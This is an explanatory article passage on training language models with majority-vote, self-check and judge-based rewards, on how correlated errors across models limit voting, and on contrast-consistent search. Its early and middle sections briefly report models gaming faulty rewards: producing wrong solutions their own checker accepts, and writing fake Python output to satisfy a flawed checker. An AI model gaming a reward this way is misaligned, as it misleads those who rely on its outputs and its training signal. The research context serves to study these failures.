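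A model can also check its own answers if checking is easier than solving. A study by He and colleagues tested this on number puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B proposed a solution, then judged whether it was correct, and the judgment set the reward. At first the model learned to produce wrong solutions that its own check accepted, and reward accuracy dropped around update 200. Reward accuracy then recovered, and true accuracy continued to rise. The version trained to follow instructions started above 60 percent and ended above 80 percent. Checking the arithmetic in these puzzles is much easier than finding the combination, but many questions offer no such shortcut.

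The reference answers that Jayalath and colleagues use can also overrule the majority, because the model that writes them may detect an error that most rollouts made and a few avoided. But since that model is a copy of the original, it is likely to repeat any misconception it shares with the rollouts.

Shen and colleagues use a separate judge that learns from gold labels. They found that most reward errors came from rewarding incorrect answers rather than from denying rewards to correct ones. In the last part of a run on MATH-500, rewarded incorrect answers made up 82 percent of the errors.

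Overall reward accuracy in that run was about 94 percent, but many rewards can be correct even when the vote is wrong. Suppose 10 of 32 rollouts give the same wrong answer and the other 22 give various other wrong answers. The vote picks a wrong label, but those 22 rollouts correctly receive no reward, so reward accuracy is 69 percent. Training still makes the 10 incorrectly rewarded rollouts more likely.

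The judge is a language model trained on a separate set of problems with known answers. Its training emphasizes cases in which counting votes fails because the majority is wrong and a minority is correct. During the main training, it scores a solution that reaches the most common answer. If it rejects that answer, it checks the second most common one, and if it rejects both, no rollout receives a reward. Suppose 18 of 32 rollouts share a wrong answer and 10 are correct. A majority vote would reward the 18, but if the judge rejects their answer and accepts the second most common one, the 10 correct rollouts receive the reward.

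To measure the effect on rewards alone, Shen and colleagues applied both rules to the same 92,160 responses. The judge reduced the number of wrong reward decisions from 5,100 to 3,365. It removed 73 percent of the rewards for incorrect answers but denied rewards to more correct ones. A simpler rule that withholds rewards when the vote is close reduced false rewards by a similar amount but lost more correct rewards than the judge did. This suggests that examining the solutions provides information that the size of the majority does not.

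Final accuracy was higher with the judge than with the plain vote in all nine combinations of model, judge and test that were tried. When the larger Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-1.7B on AMC problems, reward accuracy rose from 75 to 89 percent, and the smaller model closed 38.5 percent of the gap between training on votes and training on gold labels. When the judge was the same size as the model, the gain in final accuracy was about 1 percentage point instead of 3.

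## Why training on wrong majorities can still improve a model

Majority-vote training sometimes makes a model more accurate than its own original majority vote. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the accuracy of its majority vote over 64 samples rose from 66.4 to 85.2 percent, and its single answers after training were right more often than the original vote. This could not happen if training only strengthened the answer the model already favored on each question, so training on some questions must have helped the model answer others correctly.

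In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue that training on majority votes can improve a model even when many of the votes are wrong. Mistakes on different questions, they argue, push the model in unrelated directions and largely cancel, while correct answers push it in a shared direction and add up. This is the best reply so far to the worry that agreement rewards entrench errors. It also suggests that the worry is justified when mistakes on different questions push the model in the same direction.

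### How one update combines many questions

A training step usually covers dozens or hundreds of questions. The rewards for each question determine a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the push on every parameter. The update adds up these gradients and moves the parameters once.

Suppose the question about Australia is one of 256 in a batch. The vote rewards "Sydney", so this question's gradient pushes the model toward that answer. But the other 255 gradients act on the same parameters, and together they usually affect this answer far more. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Wilson and colleagues found that a small step along a question's own gradient changed the model's output on that question less than twice as much as an equal step along another question's gradient did. In batches of 64, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in the model's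 output on that question, for all three models they tested.

In the first batch of one training run, a wrong answer won on 76 questions that also had some correct responses. The update still made correct responses more likely on an estimated 82 percent of these questions.

A single wrong label does little harm. Serious harm requires many wrong labels that push the model's parameters in similar directions, and error coherence is the degree to which they do. If a model makes an arithmetic mistake on one problem and misreads a condition in another, rewarding both mistakes probably changes the parameters in unrelated ways. But if it gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, Istanbul as the capital of Turkey and Rio de Janeiro as the capital of Brazil, rewarding all three answers could reinforce a single habit of naming a country's most famous city.

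### Shrinkage and misdirection

Let $G_{\text{gold}}$ be the update that gold labels would give on a batch and $G_{\text{vote}}$ the update from majority votes. Any difference between them has a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp .$$

The shrinkage, $\beta$, is the share of the gold update that is lost when training on the votes. Shrinkage alone acts much like a lower learning rate. Misdirection is the length of $E_\perp$ divided by the length of $G_{\text{gold}}$, and it changes what the model learns. With no shrinkage, a misdirection of 0.2 turns the update by about 11 degrees.

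For a batch of $B$ questions, misdirection $R$ satisfies

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of questions with a wrong vote, $s_e$ is the typical size of the sideways push from a wrong vote, and $s_g$ is the typical size of a question's gold gradient. Error coherence, $\rho_e$, is the average alignment between the sideways pushes of two wrong votes, and $\rho_g$ is the same measure for gold gradients. Each is zero when the pushes or gradients it compares are unrelated. Misdirection is large when wrong votes are common and their sideways pushes are strong and aligned, and small when the gold gradients are aligned.

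The formula follows from how pushes add up. A hundred unrelated pushes of equal size partly cancel, so their total is only about ten times as long as one push. If they all point in the same direction, the total is a hundred times as long. The table gives the misdirection when 30 percent of votes are wrong, the pushes are equally strong, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02.

| Questions per update | Unrelated errors ($\rho_e=0$) | Errors as aligned as gold gradients ($\rho_e=0.02$) |
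|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Larger batches remove nearly all the misdirection from unrelated errors. With aligned errors, it never falls below $\varepsilon\,(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$, which is 0.30 in this example.

### How coherent the errors are

Wilson and colleagues calculated the updates that votes and gold labels would each produce from the same responses to mathematics problems. They compared the updates' directions using the cosine, which is 1 when two updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

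Even two gold updates differ if they come from different questions, so a cosine of 1 is too strict a standard. The researchers therefore split the questions into two halves and compared updates across them. Dividing the vote–gold cosine by the square root of the gold–gold cosine times the vote–vote cosine corrects for the differences between questions. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this gives

$$\frac{0.834}{\sqrt{0.842\times0.831}}\approx 0.997.$$

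| Model | Gold with gold | Vote with gold | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 |

The corrected values can exceed 1 by chance. They are less certain for the Llama models, with a 95 percent interval of 0.92 to 1.07 for the smaller one. But on all five models, the data showed no clear difference between the direction of the votes and the gold direction.

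Direct measurements of coherence support this. On questions where Qwen3-4B-Base's majority vote was wrong, the average cosine between two gold gradients was 0.0066. The average between two vote errors was 0.0002, no higher than between gradients from random rewards.

To separate the number of errors from their pattern, the researchers flipped some of the gold rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base between 0 and 1. In one version, they chose the flips at random. In the other, they applied the same rule to every question, removing the reward from the longest correct responses and rewarding the shortest incorrect ones. The table shows the corrected cosine with the true gold update.

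| Rewards flipped | Random flips | Flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Randomly flipping rewards weakens the average update but doesn't change its direction. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the rewards flips, the update keeps $1-2\varepsilon$ of its strength, or 60 percent when a fifth flip. The length rule favors short responses on every question, so its errors add up. At 30 percent, the update points slightly away from the gold direction.

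Rewards from majority votes behaved like randomly flipped rewards, with a corrected cosine of 0.997. But only 7.5 percent of these majority-vote rewards were wrong on this model, so this was an easier test than flipping 20 percent of rewards.

The comparison also left out questions on which all 16 responses earned the same gold reward, because gold labels produce no gradient there. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, this excluded 92 of 256 questions. Judging by the other reported figures, the model never answered these questions correctly, so the vote could reward only wrong answers. Including them kept the corrected cosine close to 1, at 0.985, but raised misdirection in that batch from 0.43 to 0.75.

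Full training runs show a similar contrast between random and patterned errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 with a deliberately faulty checker. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. When the checker accepted any response containing "python", the models learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. When it accepted any response containing "Certainly", accuracy improved but leveled off too early. The damage was smaller because a model could add that word and still do the sum properly.

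*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, likewise concludes that the harm they do depends less on the error rate than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. It adds that random errors can also lower final accuracy when the amount of training is fixed.

### Improvement on unseen problems

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems with majority votes and with gold labels. They tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, almost none of which were in the training data. The original model's majority vote over 64 samples was wrong on 66 of these problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the vote was right on 13 of those 66, or about 20 percent. Resampling an unchanged model corrects a wrong vote about 7 percent of the time, so chance explains only part of the improvement. The vote went from right to wrong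 on three of the other 68 problems.

Gold labels still worked better. On all of MATH-500, the accuracy of the majority vote over 64 samples rose from 74.7 percent to 77.2 percent with majority-vote training and to 84.5 percent with gold labels. The accuracy of single answers rose by 23.7 points with majority-vote training and 26.2 points with gold labels. Majority-vote training thus achieved about 90 percent of the gold-label gain for single answers, but only about a quarter of it for the vote. Most of the improvement came from single answers catching up with the vote, as expected from sharpening.

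Some of the improvement may also have come from better formatting. In the gold-label run, the share of responses with a readable answer rose from 67 to 84 percent in the first eight steps. The researchers also note that Qwen models can improve even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness.

In more extreme tests, He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on six problems, rewarding confidence in its own text, although its most confident response to each was usually wrong. The model's answers to two other problems still changed from wrong to right. These two were favorable cases, because the model's most confident response to them had usually been correct in an earlier experiment that trained on them directly. Training that makes a model more decisive in general will help on such problems.

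In another experiment, they trained on majority votes for 32 problems, chosen because one wrong answer had more than 40 percent of the original model's votes. After 100 steps, none of the votes on these problems was correct, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC problems had improved. Training can therefore reinforce errors on some questions while improving answers to others.

Errors canceling out cannot fully explain this result, because there were hardly any correct votes to outweigh the wrong ones. The rewarded responses may still have had useful features in common, such as a finished solution and a clearly stated answer.

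### Do errors on different questions go together?

Another way to look for shared errors is to ask a model the same set of questions many times. If a group of questions depends on a common factor that varies between passes, the model should tend to get them right or wrong together. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for such groups in 12 runs with small models and found none when every answer had its own random seed. Groups appeared when all the questions in a pass shared a seed or a set of worked examples. With a shared seed, the same random numbers could favor the same answer letter on many questions.

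This result only weakly supports the claim that errors are specific to individual questions. The test used questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. If a model answers "Sydney" and "Istanbul" on every pass, the answers don't vary, so the test cannot detect what they have in common. It could also miss small groups of questions, since it detected simulated groups of nine in at most a quarter of trials.

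Ali also compared 24 models on 500 multiple-choice questions. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in the results was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern depended mostly on Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81 percent of the time. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern followed the letters rather than the questions. When an answer counted as correct only if the model was right in all four arrangements, a borderline pattern tied to a few models remained.

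Ali did not train the models, but a preference for one letter is the kind of shared rule that could make a majority-vote reward favor wrong answers. If "A" wins the vote on many questions where it is wrong, training on those votes would reinforce the habit of choosing "A". The errors would then resemble the flips by length more than the random flips.

### Why longer runs can still collapse

Wilson and colleagues predict that majority votes will fail where many questions involve the same misconception, or where training repeats the same questions until their errors accumulate. Their training run tested neither case, because it used varied mathematics problems and lasted only 26 steps, which covered less than a quarter of the 29,000 problems. Even so, errors from different steps were slightly aligned and accumulated a little faster than unrelated errors would.

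Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained the same model for two passes through DAPO, about 540 steps. Accuracy rose and then collapsed. When they gave zero weight to every question with a wrong vote, training stayed stable. This is strong evidence that wrong votes can cause collapse in a longer run. It does not show which errors were responsible, because the zero weight removes rewards both for popular mistakes and for giving the same answer to every question.

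Some wrong votes did more damage than others. In the same study, correcting the votes whose advantages differed most from those of gold labels largely prevented collapse, while correcting the same number of randomly chosen wrong votes did not. The advantages differ most on questions like the Australian one, where every response that disagrees with the popular wrong answer is correct, so the vote trains the model in exactly the opposite direction from the gold label.

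Training on wrong majorities did not help when the training set was very small. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct repeatedly on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where nearly all its votes were wrong. Agreement approached 100 percent, and accuracy, which had started at only 0.8 percent, fell to zero. The table compares this run with the others.

| Run | Training questions | Passes | Result |
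|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | 29,000 | About 0.2 | Better on unseen problems |
| Wang, Lu and colleagues | 17,398 | 2 | Improvement, then collapse |
| He and colleagues, long run | About 17,000 | About 4 | Collapse |
| He and colleagues, wrong votes | 32 | Up to 600 | Better on unseen problems |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | 30 | Up to 240 | Wrong consensus on the training problems |

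The two small-set results are compatible because they measure different things. One concerns the questions used in training, and the other concerns new questions.

Repetition alone does not predict collapse. When He and colleagues compared training sets of different sizes, the model remained stable when trained 600 times on each question in the smallest set, but it collapsed after little more than one pass through the largest.

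Batch size may also matter. The runs that collapsed used 32 or 64 questions per step, while Wilson and colleagues used 256, so unrelated errors had less chance to cancel within each step of the collapsed runs.

Error coherence can also change during training. Egashira and colleagues saw collapse even when the faulty checker accepted very few wrong responses at the start, because the models learned to produce more of them. Something similar could happen when a model starts answering 0 or 1 to every question. At first, such answers win few votes and have little effect on the average error. Once they win many, the wrong votes all reward the same behavior, and a larger batch cannot cancel them. This would explain why votes can look harmless early in training and cause collapse later, but none of these studies tracked error coherence through a collapse.

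The benefit also depends on the subject. Wang, Lu and colleagues report that training Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes achieved about two thirds of the gain from training on gold labels in mathematics, but only about a quarter on logic puzzles. They did not measure whether errors on the puzzles were more coherent than those in mathematics.

Fixing the labels in advance made training more stable for Shafayat and colleagues, but it may also slow learning. Wilson and colleagues calculated that at step 20 of their run, votes from the original model would deliver only 63 percent of the gold update and votes from the current model 98 percent, even though the two sets of votes were almost equally accurate.

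## Why different models give the same wrong answer

A vote among separately trained models seems safer than a vote among rollouts from one model, because different models might make different mistakes. This advantage shrinks the more often the models are wrong on the same questions.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet studied groups that decide a yes-or-no question by majority vote. His theorem assumes that every voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and that voters err independently. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) describes results of this kind as the technical core of arguments that democracies tend to decide well. It also surveys later research, some of which reaches rival conclusions,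 such as that very large groups can remain fallible.

The theorem depends mostly on the assumption that the models' errors are independent. Suppose each model in a panel is right on 70 percent of yes-or-no questions. In the first case, all errors are independent. In the second, a misconception affects a fifth of the questions. Each model is right on only 10 percent of those questions and 85 percent of the others, which still averages to 70 percent. The table shows how often a majority vote is right in each case.

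| Models voting | Independent errors | Shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 75.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 79.6% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 80.0% |

With the misconception, the vote's accuracy never exceeds 80 percent. Adding models makes the wrong answer more likely to win on the affected questions. One model gets 10 percent of them right, while a vote among nine gets less than 0.1 percent right.

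The correlation between two models' errors in this example is 0.43. To see its general effect, let $\bar X$ be the share of $N$ models that answer a question correctly, $p$ their accuracy and $\rho$ the correlation between any two of them. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of this share as

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X)=\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr).$$

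If $\rho$ is zero, the variance shrinks toward zero as models are added. Otherwise it levels off at $p(1-p)\rho$. The same variance would come from a smaller number of independent voters,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho},$$

which can never exceed $1/\rho$. With a correlation of 0.43, even a thousand models are worth only about 2.3 independent votes.

Real questions don't divide neatly into ordinary and affected ones. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyzes a smoother case, where each model has a score on each question and errs if the score falls below a threshold. If the scores have correlation $r$ and each model has accuracy $a$, the error rate of a very large panel approaches

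$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-a)}{\sqrt{r}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $a=0.7$ and $r=0.5$, the panel still errs on about 23 percent of questions. As $r$ approaches 1, the error rate rises to 30 percent, the same as for one model.

### How often models are wrong together

The largest measurement of how often two models choose the same wrong answer comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which looked only at questions that both models got wrong. Among 71 models answering four-option questions, pairs chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random choices among the wrong options. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, most with ten options, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random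 choices.

More accurate models agreed on more of their errors. The researchers' regression for the first set predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation above average in accuracy, would choose the same wrong option about 74 percent of the time when both are wrong. One possible explanation is that better models are becoming more alike. Another is that the hardest questions, where better models make most of their errors, have the most tempting wrong options.

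Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what these correlations cost a panel. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The most common answer among 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were worth

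$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.18$$

independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs and the best single model on 71.8 percent. Nine independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 percent. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, where independence predicts fewer than one.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

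Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas Kohli estimates that independent voters would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. Independent but fallible models should disagree fairly often. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time. Their majority is almost always right, but at least two advisers dissent on about 61 percent of questions. If a panel disagrees much less than this on questions that aren't easy, its errors are probably correlated.

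Models also tend to give the same wrong answers to legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote scored 0.843, below the best model's 0.905, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. The researchers conclude that the models collectively have the answers but voting cannot recover them.

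The 98.4 percent figure doesn't support this conclusion, because 15 models guessing at random would include at least one right answer on 98.7 percent of four-option questions. The 87 percent figure also needs a baseline. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it would be high even without shared misconceptions. For two failing models guessing at random among three wrong options, that share would average 67 percent. The vote lost to the best model but did about 10 points better than the average one, which matters because a developer without an answer key may not know which model is best.

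Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether agreement indicates correctness, mostly by sampling the same model repeatedly. On about three quarters of the GPQA science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80 percent of its samples, and 48 percent of those answers were wrong. In a smaller check, Ding compared GPT-4.1's errors with those of three Claude models on 46 questions. The last column of the table shows how many matches each model's general preference for certain answer letters would produce by chance.

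| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 3.2 |

The models clearly shared some errors, but the samples are tiny, and the result for Opus could be chance ($p=0.07$).

Voting can still help when errors are only partly correlated. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes a program that identifies members of the public in recordings of city council meetings by taking a vote among three classifiers. The classifiers use the same AI model but receive different inputs. Between 24 and 30 percent of each classifier's errors were unique to it. The vote was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 84.7 to 86.7 percent for the individual classifiers.

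### Where shared errors come from

One explanation is that the models learned from much the same text. Dietrich and List make a similar point about courts in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*. Jurors all hear the same evidence and don't observe the crime themselves, so misleading evidence misleads all of them, and a larger jury only becomes more certain of what the evidence suggests. Text that often calls Sydney the capital of Australia could mislead many models in the same way.

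This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tests it by training similar models on different text. The evidence is stronger for some other causes, and for ruling them out in particular cases.

**Position bias.** When Ding shuffled the options of 48 GPQA questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority vote fell from 50 to 29 percent. The model's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 35 percent of questions. The model chose D only about 16 percent of the time in both the original and shuffled versions. Two models that both rarely choose D would give the same wrong answer more often, for reasons unrelated to the science. But position cannot explain the correlation that Kohli measured, which stayed at about 0.39 to 0.40 when the prompt listed the labels in reverse order. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

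It takes a person to find flawed questions. Liu inspected six of the 198 GPQA questions. On each, four models from different developers had given the same answer, and the grading program had marked it wrong. On two of them, the models were right and the program had failed to recognize the answer's format. Among the ten hardest questions in the Colombian benchmark, two required a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

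Mistakes in the answer key could also explain why accurate models seem to share more errors. If the key is wrong on a question, the models that answer it correctly will be counted as making the same mistake.

**Tempting wrong options.** People who write multiple-choice tests usually include wrong options that a careless or misinformed person would choose. These options can also attract models that otherwise have little in common. In the larger dataset Kim and colleagues used, sharing a company raised agreement on errors by 6.6 points, and sharing an underlying architecture raised it by 7.6. Pairs that shared neither still had most of the excess agreement over chance. This suggests that the cause affects nearly all models, so it could be tempting options, widely shared training text or both.

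Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth four to six independent votes on the same kinds of questions, about twice as many as the nine models. This suggests that the questions don't fully explain why models give the same wrong answer, although the comparison somewhat favors people because their own majority defined the correct answers.

**Shared conventions.** The other four questions Liu inspected involved conventions common to all four models. One asked for an enthalpy of formation, and every model answered 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key had 11.44 kilojoules per gram. Another described an absorption line from a distant source. Every model named the best-known hydrogen line, but the expected answer was the cold gas between stars. Like focal answers, these are the associations that come to mind first.

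Buying models from different companies does not remove these causes. In the legal test, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Buyers may also be unable to tell from a company's name how a model was made. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, although the two models have no publicly stated connection.

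Many models can share an error on one question without repeating it on others. The enthalpy and hydrogen mistakes have little in common, so they probably lack the error coherence that makes wrong votes harmful in training. Other shared errors do recur. When all nine models in Kohli's panel were wrong, about half the time they saw a contradiction that people did not. A model trained to match that panel could learn to report contradictions too readily on every question.

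### Predicting which models will fail together

A developer who wants a more independent panel would like to choose its members without an answer key. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose doing this by compressing the models' writing. If two texts have similar patterns, a compression program can store them together in little more space than one of them needs alone. For texts $x$ and $y$, with $C$ the compressed length, the distance between them is

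$$\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}.$$

Researchers collected 50 replies from each of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and calculated the average distance between every pair of models. To remove the effect of how often particular characters occur, they repeated the calculation on scrambled copies of the replies and kept only the part of the distance that depended on order. They then tested whether this remaining distance predicted shared wrong answers on ten other benchmarks.

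More distant pairs of models tended to share fewer failures, but the relationship was weak. After adjustment for accuracy and for how similar the replies were in meaning, the average rank correlation between distance and shared failure was −0.22, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. The measure of shared failure fell from 0.167 in the closest fifth of pairs to 0.086 in the most distant fifth. Distance in meaning alone did not predict shared failure after accounting for accuracy, so two models can discuss different ideas and still be wrong together.

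The baseline accounted for tempting wrong options by measuring how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong answer. Shared failures remained above this baseline even for the most distant pairs of models, though this may be partly because the same questions are hard for all models. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a panel of distant models would vote more accurately, which a developer would need to know.

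### Consensus across models as a reward

A vote among different models can be more accurate than a vote among samples from one model, even when the models' errors are correlated. Liu measured an average error correlation of 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models from the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. By the formula for effective votes, unlimited samples from one model would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent votes, and unlimited models from different families to about 2.1. On AIME 2024, a vote among four models, with one answer from each, was right on 70.0 percent of the problems, compared with 43.3 percent for 32 samples from one of them. The four-model vote was also more accurate on larger sets of olympiad mathematics and science questions.

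To test whether this advantage carries over to training, Liu had a model write eight solutions to each of 6,000 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. For each problem, Liu kept up to two solutions whose answers matched a target, then trained the model to imitate them. The target was the model's own majority answer, the consensus of three other models, or the gold label. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

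| Model and target | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, own vote | +1.5 | −2.3 | −0.7 |
| 1.5B, other models | +4.5 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| 1.5B, gold label | +5.5 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| 7B, own vote | +9.0 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| 7B, other models | +8.5 | +5.7 | +2.7 |
| 7B, gold label | +10.5 | +1.7 | +2.7 |

On MATH-500, the smaller model gained three times as much from the other models' consensus as from its own vote, and nearly as much as it did from gold labels. Liu writes that the consensus did at least as well as the model's own vote on every test, but the larger model gained slightly more from its own vote on MATH-500 and GPQA. It gained more from the consensus on GSM8K.

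Each result comes from a single training run, and some of the differences are probably noise. For example, the larger model's GSM8K score improved 4 points more with other models' consensus than with gold labels, which is hard to explain otherwise because the gold labels were the correct answers to the training problems.

Liu attributes the smaller model's gain to the other models making different mistakes. But the gain may instead have come from their answers being more accurate, since two of the three specialize in mathematics and have about 7 billion parameters. The gain mostly disappeared when the trained model was about as large as the others, which fits either account. Training on the answers of one strong outside model would help distinguish the two explanations. If training on the consensus still worked better, the accuracy of the individual models could not fully explain the gain.

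The other models did not change during training, so Liu's experiment left out the feedback that makes repeated majority voting unstable. The outcome could differ if all the models were trained on one another's votes.

### Agreement among judges

The same problem affects panels that grade answers. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of whether an answer was correct. The best panel of three was right 89.61 percent of the time, only 0.06 points more than the best single judge. When Kohli weighted a panel's votes, using gold labels to give more accurate judges more weight, its accuracy on the original task rose by only 0.2 points. Removing one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised it by 1.3 points.

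A panel can still be useful for deciding how much agreement to require. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a model of correlated voting to 28 language models on four tasks. It uses the fitted model to choose a voting threshold when accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are not equally harmful. A developer who mainly wants to avoid rewarding wrong answers might require more than a simple majority, though this would also reward fewer correct ones.

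*From Individual to Common* (Yin and Shi, 2026) also uses agreement to select training data, for open-ended requests such as creative writing. Yin and Shi sampled two GPT-4o replies to each of 10,000 prompts. Two reward models, programs trained to score replies as people would, each chose the better reply in each pair, and they agreed on about 6,300 pairs. Yin and Shi then trained a small model to prefer the chosen replies. The score below is the average of two chat tests in which an AI judge compares the model's replies with those of a reference model.

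| Training pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 42.6 |
| About 6,000, both judges agree | 55.9 |
| About 6,000, one judge | 52.1 or 52.0 |
| 10,000, one judge | 56.4 or 54.7 |

For the same amount of data, pairs on which the judges agreed were more useful. But training on all 10,000 pairs with the better single judge's grades worked slightly better. Both judges had to grade the full set to find the agreed pairs, so the method saves training time but not grading. The judges may have agreed mainly where one reply was clearly better, in which case the benefit came from clearer examples rather than from two independent opinions.

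Requiring more judges to agree made the results worse. On one of the chat tests, the score fell from 52.2 with two judges to 50.8 with three and 46.7 with four. The stricter rules also left fewer pairs, 4,000 with three judges and 3,000 with four, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of stricter agreement from the effect of having less data.

These scores measure which replies judges like. On PopQA, a test of less familiar facts, the model's accuracy fell from 22.4 percent before training on the judges' consensus to 20.8 percent after.

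## Tests that set a salient feature against the truth

When a popular answer is wrong, it is usually hard to tell why it was popular. A more direct test adds a feature unrelated to the truth, such as an extra exclamation point, to randomly chosen answers and measures whether a method starts to favor them. Researchers have run such tests mainly on methods for finding out what a model itself treats as true. These methods search for labels that are consistent with each other across many statements, without using gold labels. They therefore reward agreement between a model's judgments on different questions, whereas a majority vote rewards agreement between its answers to the same question.

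### Contrast-consistent search

A model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions even if its internal activity distinguishes true statements from false ones. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) presents contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method meant to read that distinction directly from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

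CCS first turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Is Canberra the capital of Australia? Yes" and the same question followed by "No". The model processes both, and the program records the activations at the end of each. The most obvious difference is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", so the program subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No". A probe, which is a simple formula with one adjustable weight per activation, then converts each list into a probability that the text is true. Let $p^+$ be the probability for "Yes" and $p^-$ the probability for "No". Training adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible, on average over all questions:

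$$\bigl[p^+-(1-p^-)\bigr]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2 .$$

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalizes uncertainty, because a probe that gave every text a probability of 0.5 would otherwise get a perfect score. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy over ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any general preference for one answer, gave 67.2 percent, and a probe trained on gold labels reached 83.7 percent. The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

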